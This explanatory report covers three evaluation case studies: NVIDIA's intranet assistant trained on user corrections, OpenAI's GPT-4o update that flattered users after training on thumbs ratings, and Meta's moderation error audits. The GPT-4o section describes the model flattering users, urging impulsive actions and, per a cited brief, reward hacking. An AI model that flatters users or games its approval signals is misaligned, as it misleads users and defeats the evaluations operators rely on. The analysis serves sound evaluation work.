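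Ten rephrasing errors were too few to train a model, so the team generated more data. They corrected four of the errors and gave the corrected versions as examples to Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model. The model then generated about 5,000 questions with suitable rephrasings from pages on the company intranet. The team used 80% of this data for training, 10% for adjustments during training and 10% for the final test.

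*AI Evals* supports using synthetic data to test a known failure that is rare in real use, but warns that such data can't show how common the failure is and may miss details in specialised fields. The guide also advises against generating data for a problem that engineers can fix directly. A list of company acronyms might have been enough to fix the "RESS" problem.

### What the results support

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters to replace the original, which had 70 billion, at both stages.

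| Measure | Original model | Smaller trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Routing time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rephrasing accuracy (synthetic questions) | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The routing result is good evidence that a much smaller model can do the same job faster, though the new router is no more accurate than the old one. Before training, the small model chose the right expert 14% of the time, and adapting the prompt to it raised this to 86%.

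The score also doesn't show that the new router avoids the old mistakes. An accuracy of 96% on 274 items means about 11 errors. If the team split the data at random, about 13 of the 32 corrections ended up in the test set, so the new router could repeat most of those mistakes and still score 96%. Shukla and colleagues report that it now sends the Canadian vacation question to the right expert, but they don't say whether that question was in the training data. If it was, the router may just have memorised it.

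The improvement in rephrasing is less certain. On about 500 test questions, a gain of 3.7 percentage points is 18 or 19 questions, which could be chance. The same language model also wrote the training and test questions from the same four examples, so the smaller model may have learned the style of those questions, an advantage the original didn't have. Employees' own questions would be a fairer test, but Shukla and colleagues don't report results on them.

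NVIDIA does have a test of complete answers, with about 300 questions on benefits, holidays, policies and IT, each paired with an accepted answer and the sources that NVInfo should cite. Before the changes, an automated judge gave NVInfo 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. Shukla and colleagues report no score or thumbs-down count from after the changes, so the study doesn't show that employees now receive fewer wrong answers.

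### How to grow an evaluation set

A complaint should become a test item only after a person has confirmed the error. One reason is that 108 of the flags at NVIDIA were false. Another is that the automated judge tested by Don-Yehiya and colleagues did even worse on complaints from real conversations than on planted mistakes. It chose the answer that resolved the complaint in 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one.

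The reviewer then has to write the accepted answer, which can be harder than spotting the error. One worked example in the NVIDIA judge's instructions includes the question of who heads a department called "wwfo". The explanation in the 2025 paper names the finance expert as the right choice. The conference version of *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) gives the people expert instead. The earlier example could teach the judge to approve the wrong routing. Some questions have two acceptable answers, and the item should then list both.

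Duplicates give popular questions too much weight. At NVIDIA they made up 76 of the 761 examples, or 10%. Engineers should remove them before splitting the data, because a model can answer a test question from memory if the same question was in its training data. Exact matching won't catch them all, since "How many vacation days do I get in Canada?" is nearly the same as the question NVInfo failed.

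*AI Evals* points out that engineers who repeatedly adjust a system after looking at its test score will gradually fit it to the test examples, even if the system never trains on them. The guide recommends using one set for making adjustments and another that nobody uses until the end. A confirmed failure can be used for training or for the final test, but not both, so dividing the 32 failures leaves few for each.

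Accepted answers also go out of date. NVIDIA's instructions for writing synthetic questions include a question about the next NTech conference and give "upcoming ntech 2024" as a suitable search. A system that correctly searched for the 2026 conference today would fail that item. The set of experts can also change. The 2025 paper lists seven, including one for policies, while the 2026 version lists six, two of which handle policies together. If the system itself changed, engineers would have to correct every item that names the Policies Expert.

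Other items still have correct answers, but the system always passes them. Those that are cheap to grade can stay. *AI Evals* suggests running the expensive ones less often or retiring them. It makes an exception for serious errors, such as disclosing confidential information, which it would still test for before each release.

A regression set also helps catch fixes that break something else. Anthropic warns that teams without evaluations discover problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others. NVIDIA calls its 300 questions a regression dataset, but describes them as covering a range of subjects, not as past failures. Engineers should report the score on past failures separately. If NVIDIA had reported a separate score for the 32 corrections, readers would know whether the new router had learned from them.

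The operator needs a representative sample of real questions to estimate how often the system errs. If the router's 96% accuracy held for all 26,000 queries, about 1,040 would have gone to the wrong expert, and the 32 confirmed errors would be 3% of them. At the same accuracy, a person checking the routing of 500 random queries would find about 20 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 2.6% and 6.1%. *AI Evals* recommends investigating when the lower end of such a range crosses the alarm limit. With a limit of 5%, that would take about 35 errors in the 500, a measured rate of 7%.

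## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which users rated well and which flattered them

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much as NVIDIA used them to improve two parts of a staff assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

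Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic answer counts as a wrong output. But the users who tried the update before launch liked it.

### How ratings became part of the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company trains its updates. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with weighted reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

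OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the approval signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
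|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favors the candid answer when approval has 20% of the weight, but it favors the flattering one at 40%, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval would therefore look harmless if engineers tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

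Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's hard to say how much the ratings were to blame.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison for Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on an answer, then used its predictions as a reward. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at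 0.3.

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The tone also became more bubbly. Optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the heart to close a conversation. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, but the answers also changed for users who gave no hearts.

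### The checks before launch

OpenAI checked the April update in four ways. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Staff talked with the model and judged its behavior | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
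| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports nothing that blocked the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so testing for it was feasible. Without a measurement, OpenAI also could not set a level of flattery that would trigger an alarm.

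The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because OpenAI had used thumbs data in both. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. Meta's heart predictor has the same limitation. Across ten models that Meta hadn't trained for hearts, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions. It is a good forecast of hearts, but Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

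### When testers and metrics disagree

The expert testers noticed something wrong, but OpenAI says that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but both say that OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user data.

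Good results in the A/B and offline tests were weak evidence that the testers were mistaken. Users tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model might not have scored worse in the A/B test, and the offline tests weren't designed to detect sycophancy. There was still a reasonable case for launching. A few people's unease is hard to verify, the A/B test drew on far more users than the spot checks did, and a company that let any tester's impression stop a release would lose some good updates.

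OpenAI could have checked the testers' impression with a measurement. For instance, reviewers could have read a few hundred pairs of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, and counted the answers that praised a bad idea. If the new version had praised bad ideas no more often than the old one, OpenAI would have had a much better reason to overrule the testers.

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the company went ahead even though its Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. The brief describes the result as reward hacking, in which a system exploits its feedback mechanism to gain superficial approval.

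### From the rollout to the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday, 28 April they began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

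User feedback helped expose the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Engineers can learn from such a complaint what is wrong, which they can't learn from a thumbs-up or a side-by-side preference. OpenAI still calls thumbs ratings often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, though this reason supports relying on thumbs-downs more than on thumbs-ups.

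OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Because the emails praised ChatGPT, a system that sorted messages into positive and negative would probably have counted them as successes.

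The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can miss a fault that grows a little with each update. A fixed limit on the share of sycophantic answers would catch gradual growth if reviewers kept applying the same standard.

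### Approval and correctness

A rating records whether a user approved of an answer. Users will probably notice a broken link and disapprove, but they may approve of an answer because it wrongly tells them that they were right in an argument.

Sharma and colleagues examined a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The rate was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice, a harm that many of them recognized and said they regretted. The comparison is rough because an automated classifier picked out the cases and each rating applied to a whole conversation.

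Experiments give firmer evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People rated the sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Afterwards, they were also more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

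Nobody could check who was at fault in those private conflicts, so a second experiment, with 804 people, used written scenarios in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants again rated the sycophantic reply 9% higher, although it contradicted the community's verdict.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with factual accuracy. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and tested each version on questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time. The version with no special instructions did so 59.6% of the time, and the version told to agree even if that made it less accurate did so 8.7% of the time.

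Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions that had scored 59.6% and 8.7%. These results don't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from a different task and the most accurate version may have sounded colder.

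Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 80% of an old version's ratings are thumbs-ups and 82% of a new version's are. With 1,000 ratings each, the margin of error on either figure is about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. With 100,000 each, the margin is about 0.25 points, and the operator can be confident that raters prefer the new version, but its answers could still be wrong more often. Higher participation helps with errors that users notice but don't bother to report.

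Removing ratings from training would not fully solve the problem either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) uses a theoretical model of a company that wants its AI to look reliable. In this model, if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, and the company advertises high enough precision, users check the AI less when it shifts its answers towards what they already believe. This incentive exists even if nobody rewards agreement.

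Conventional reward models may not prevent the problem either. Sharma and colleagues took one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. When they chose the answer it scored highest from up to 32 per prompt, the share of distorting answers did not change much.

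### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to spot checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says that OpenAI has changed how it uses feedback, without explaining how, and that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

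Return visits are a poor check on flattery. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to the April version, and participants in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. The conflict between reducing flattery and keeping users coming back arose again after OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, which some users found colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

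OpenAI has also begun to measure sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In a random sample of live answers from early A/B tests, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o in answers to free users and 75% less often in answers to paying users.

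Unlike thumbs ratings, the live figures don't depend on whether the user was pleased. But OpenAI calls them preliminary and gives them only relative to GPT-4o, so they don't show how often GPT-5 is still sycophantic. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on it, and human reviewers would be a useful independent check.

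In October 2025 OpenAI published new test sets for sensitive conversations, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a later method for checking a model's answers to real conversations before any user sees them. Engineers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for unwanted behavior. OpenAI piloted this method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, using conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

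Across several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15. The largest errors were about ten times greater, and the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Sycophancy is probably common enough to measure this way, but the graders need instructions to look for it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories that OpenAI tracks with this method, including emotional reliance, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, but none is named sycophancy.

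## Meta's audits and its higher threshold for automatic removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an estimate of how often its content moderation went wrong, whereas OpenAI released its flattering update without measuring how often the model flattered people. In early 2025, Meta raised its action threshold, the level of confidence its software needed to remove a post.

An automatic removal system can remove a post that breaks no rule or leave up one that does. A higher threshold reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts up.

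### What Meta estimated and what it changed

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that it estimated one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day.

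Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It gave other systems additional signals. It also required more confidence before removing content, by raising thresholds and sometimes adding layers of review.

The effect of the higher threshold is hard to isolate because Meta made other changes in the same period. For less severe violations, it now relies more on users to report a post before it acts. It also relaxed its rules on topics such as gender and dropped its US fact-checkers. According to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), an AFP news report, many people saw the end of fact-checking as an attempt to appease the Trump administration, so the error estimate was probably not the only motive for the overhaul.

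### Estimating an error rate from a sample

Meta's estimates come from samples, but its explanations of the method don't include sample sizes. The invented assistant, which gives 100,000 answers a week, is easier to work with. Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen answers and find 16 errors, or 4%. Another 400 answers might have contained 12 errors or 21, so the 4% needs a margin. The usual formula for a 95% margin is

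1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers checked. Here it gives about 1.9 percentage points, for a range of 2.1% to 5.9%. If reviewers repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

With an alarm limit of 5%, this audit can't settle whether the assistant is above or below it. If the true rate rose to 6%, a typical audit of 400 would find 24 errors, and the range around that result (3.7% to 8.3%) would still include 4%. Because of the square root, reviewers have to check four times as many answers to halve the margin. They would need about 1,475 answers for a margin of one point and 5,900 for half a point. (Comparing two test runs needs a different calculation, because both results are uncertain.)

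The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence. After 400 answers without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 wrong answers a week. Reviewers would have to check 30,000 answers without finding an error to lower the bound to 0.01%, the rate of dangerous medicine errors in the earlier example.

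### Checking more of the risky answers

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of work if they know where errors are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the assistant's weekly answers are about refunds and 90,000 are about other topics. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 40 refund answers. In a stratified audit, the operator divides the answers into groups and samples each group separately, such as 200 refund answers and 200 others.

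| | Refund answers | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a week | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Answers checked | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 62 | 2 |
| Weekly answers that each checked answer represents | 50 | 450 |
| Estimated errors a week | 3,100 | 900 |

Reviewers found errors in 64 of the 400 answers they sampled, or 16%. Refund answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic, so the operator has to weight each error by the number of answers it represents. The weighted total is 4,000 errors in 100,000 answers, which puts the assistant's error rate at 4%.

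The margin is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. It is only approximate, since one more error among the other answers would add 450 to the weekly estimate. If refund answers turned out to be no worse than the rest, oversampling them would make the overall margin wider than with a simple random sample, because half the reviews would have gone to a tenth of the traffic.

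### When reviewers disagree

The margin accounts only for luck in the choice of answers. It assumes that reviewers judge every answer correctly, and they don't.

Suppose two people independently check the same 400 answers. One marks 16 as wrong and the other marks 20, with 12 answers marked by both. Their verdicts match on 97% of all answers, largely because most answers are fine. They agree on only half of the 24 answers that either person marked as wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The error rate is 3% if an error needs both votes and 6% if it needs only one. A third reviewer would have to settle the 12 disputed answers.

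A tiebreaker corrects individual mistakes but not a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share. A shared misunderstanding distorts the measured error rate more when the errors being counted are rare. If 0.1% of the posts people see break a rule, and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless post in a thousand as a violation, the measured rate will be about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

### How Meta measures both kinds of mistake

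Meta estimates wrongful removals by auditing a sample of the content it has acted against. Reviewers label each item again, and the share that broke the rules is the precision of Meta's enforcement. According to Meta's page *Precision*, two people may review an item, with a third to break ties. The measure covers most enforcement actions on the two platforms.

A sample of removals contains no posts that the system missed. Facebook used to emphasize its proactive rate more, which is the share of removed content that it found before anyone reported it. The rate exceeded 97% for hate speech in 2021, but Facebook (2021) pointed out that it doesn't show what the company is missing. A platform that removed 1,000 hateful posts, 970 of them before anyone reported them, would have a proactive rate of 97% even if another 9,000 stayed up.

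Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how staff take a sample of views, look at the whole post behind each one and label it. Ten views of rule-breaking posts in a sample of 10,000 would give a prevalence of 0.1%. Meta counts views because a post may reach nobody or a million people. Pinterest uses the same measure for the same reason, and reports it daily.

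Meta uses stratified sampling for some violations. If people see a violation more often in Facebook groups than in the main feed, reviewers check more views from groups. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, reviewers often find too few examples to estimate a rate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit, as in the zero-errors case.

These samples have to be large because Meta's published ranges are often only 0.01 percentage points wide, such as 0.06–0.07%. With simple random sampling, a range that narrow would require sampling about a million views, though stratification can reduce that number. The measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, so it can't show whether harmful content there has increased.

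### What happened after the change

According to its first-quarter report, Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the US between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, the reduction had reached more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta published its first global precision figures in December, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

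Prevalence stayed about level for most types of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table also draws on Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) for late 2025 and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026.

| Quarter | Enforcement mistakes | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
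|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals, in December | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
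| Q4 2025 | Steady, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence of violent and graphic content roughly tripled in 18 months. A reader has to put several reports together to see this, because each report compares one period with the one before and presents the rise as an exception to otherwise stable figures. OpenAI's comparisons of each GPT-4o update with the previous version had a similar weakness.

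It is unclear how much of the increase is real. Meta says that its efforts to reduce mistakes caused the rise in the second quarter of 2025 and part of the rise in the first. But it attributes the third-quarter increase largely to better-trained reviewers, who label the samples differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same reason for an earlier rise and adds that the platform did not contain more violating content. Both explanations are plausible, because a small change in labeling can double a rate this low. Meta could test them by having the retrained reviewers relabel a stored sample from 2024. If they found a prevalence of 0.15% where the original labels gave 0.07%, most of the increase would be due to the change in labeling.

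The figures for mistakes are also hard to compare over time. A 75% cut sounds much larger than a change from 10–20% of removals to about 10%. One reason may be that the cut applies to the United States and the precision figures to the whole world. The cut may also refer to the number of mistakes rather than their share of removals. If a platform makes 60 mistakes in 400 removals and later makes 15 in 150, it has cut its mistakes by 75%, but its error rate has fallen only from 15% to 10%. Most of the improvement would then come from removing fewer posts.

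Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. The rate is so low because it is a share of all content, and Meta never removed the vast majority of posts. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

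Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period. If the bug lasted two days, the total for the quarter would have risen by only about 2%.

### A threshold review

A hypothetical example shows how an operator can decide whether to raise its threshold for automatic removal. A platform's software removes 10,000 items a week, and an audit finds that 15% of the removals are wrong. At a higher threshold, the software would remove 5,000 items a week, and 4% of those removals would be wrong.

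| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless items removed by mistake | 1,500 | 200 |
| Harmful items removed | 8,500 | 4,800 |

The higher threshold would affect only the 5,000 items whose scores lie between the two thresholds, all of which the software now removes. About 74% of them (3,700) are harmful and would stay up. The other 26% (1,300) are harmless, so mistaken removals would fall from 1,500 to 200.

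The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so it can't be determined from the error rate alone. Let the harm from leaving up one harmful item be 1.

| Cost of one wrongful removal | Total cost at old threshold | Total cost at higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 5,700 |

If a wrongful removal and a missed harmful item are equally bad, the platform should keep the old threshold, even though 15% of its removals are wrong. The higher threshold is better if a wrongful removal is more than about 2.85 times as bad as a missed item (3,700 divided by 1,300). Harmful items that score below the old threshold stay up either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

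The same reasoning gives a rule for a single item. If the item has a probability p of being harmful, removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, where W is the harm done by a wrongful removal. Leaving it up has an expected harm of p × H, where H is the harm done by missing a harmful item. The platform should remove the item when p is greater than W / (W + H). If W and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. The rule works only if the software's scores are accurate probabilities, which reviewers can test by checking whether about 75% of the items scored around 0.75 are harmful.

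The harm from wrongful removals and missed violations varies with the type of content, so one threshold for everything would be a poor choice. Missing a credible death threat is far worse than missing an insult. Meta's policy broadly reflects this, since it still actively searches for the most serious violations and mostly waits for reports of milder ones. But wrongful removals hurt the people who posted, while missed threats hurt the people threatened, and audits can't determine how much weight to give each harm.

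The platform could also send the 5,000 items in the middle to human reviewers. If the reviewers judged them all correctly, they would remove the 3,700 harmful items and leave up the 1,300 harmless ones, but they would have to do 5,000 reviews a week.

### Why an audit of removals isn't enough

After the change, an audit of the hypothetical platform's removals would find an error rate of 4%, down from 15%. The audit would not include the 3,700 harmful items that the platform no longer removes.

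The operator could have used the same audit to predict the loss before raising the threshold. If reviewers record the software's score for every removal they check, they can see what share of the items between the two thresholds is harmful. From a random sample of 400 of those items, they would estimate that 3,700 are harmful, give or take about 215. After the threshold goes up, the operator can keep sampling this group if the software records which items it would previously have removed.

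The audit still can't reveal harmful items that scored below the old threshold. If users post 10,000 harmful items a week, raising the threshold would lower the software's recall, the share of harmful items it removes, from 85% to 48%. If they post 40,000, recall would fall from 21% to 12%. Precision is the same in both cases, so the operator needs a sample of everything users see to tell which case applies. Most posts in that sample will be harmless, which makes reviewing it the expensive part of the work.

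### What appeals add and what they miss

When Meta removes a post, the person who wrote it can often appeal for another review. This feedback can supply facts that software and reviewers lack, such as whether a post repeats a slur in order to complain about it. In July 2026, Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Jewish users said Meta had removed posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

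Facebook began publishing the number of appeals and restored posts after an outside review of its metrics, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Facebook, 2019). Meta's *Appealed content* warns against using the number of appeals to measure accuracy, because people appeal for many reasons. The number of restored posts is also an imperfect measure of mistakes. Meta's *Restored content* explains that Meta corrects some errors before anyone appeals and restores some posts it was right to remove, for example when a malicious link becomes safe.

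Suppose people on the invented platform appeal 20% of wrongful removals and 5% of justified ones, and the second review is always right.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 300 | 40 |
| Appeals against justified removals | 425 | 240 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 41% | 14% |
| True share of removals that are wrong | 15% | 4% |

At both thresholds, the success rate of appeals is far higher than the error rate. The number of restored posts and the number of mistakes both fall by 87%, so restorations can show the trend in mistakes if people's habits and the quality of the second review stay the same. Meta also reported fewer appeals and restorations in early 2025. This is consistent with fewer mistakes, but removing less content would also have reduced appeals.

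Outside bodies receive an even less typical selection of cases. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media companies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2025), it had made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of them. These users cared enough to take their complaint outside the company, so the error rate across all removals could still be 10%. The figure does suggest that platforms' own checks miss many mistakes.

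An appeal works only if the second reviewer can recognize the first one's mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If the second model misreads a post the same way the first did, the ban stands and nobody counts it as an error.

No one can appeal against a post that stays up, although users can report it. Their reports could reveal the 3,700 harmful items, but only if someone sees the post, objects to it and expects a response. Members of a group who all enjoy the same hateful posts are unlikely to report them.

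### How Meta and its critics see the trade-off

Meta describes enforcement as a balance between the risk of missing harmful posts if it is too narrow and subjecting too many people to frustrating penalties if it is too broad. The company argues that it has reduced mistakes with little downside, because prevalence barely changed for most types of content.

EFF, a digital rights group, had long criticized Meta for removing legitimate speech. When Meta announced plans to reduce automated flags and add staff for appeals, EFF called these changes positive in theory but cautioned that the problem needed a careful and sincere fix.

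SMEX, another digital rights organization, disputes the evidence that prevalence stayed level. Reviewers identify violations using Meta's rules, which changed in January 2025. A post that counted as hateful under the 2024 rules but is acceptable now no longer counts toward the prevalence figure, even though people still see it. Meta could test this objection by asking reviewers to label the same set of recent posts under both the old and the new rules.

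The removal figures also raise doubts. Meta removed 5.8 million items of hate speech from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. When the royal commissioner asked for a plausible explanation, Good said he didn't know and didn't want to speculate. He accepted that some content may stay up because nobody reports it, but said Meta was monitoring this very carefully.

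Fewer mistakes can probably explain only part of the drop. At Meta's general error estimate of 10–20%, 0.6 to 1.2 million of the 5.8 million removals were wrong. Eliminating all of those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the decline at most. The rest would have to come from looser rules, less hate speech or more missed posts. However, the error rate may have been higher for hate speech than for other content, since identifying hate speech often depends on context.

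The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, looked for missed posts by analyzing nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its policies. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, eNCA reports. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025.

Both statements could be true. Comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so threats against them could rise steeply without noticeably changing the overall figure. Meta also treats hateful conduct, the subject of its reply, separately from violent threats. However, a comparison of two periods can't show that the policy caused the rise, since American politics also changed between them. A similar count on a platform that had kept its rules would help check whether the policy was responsible.

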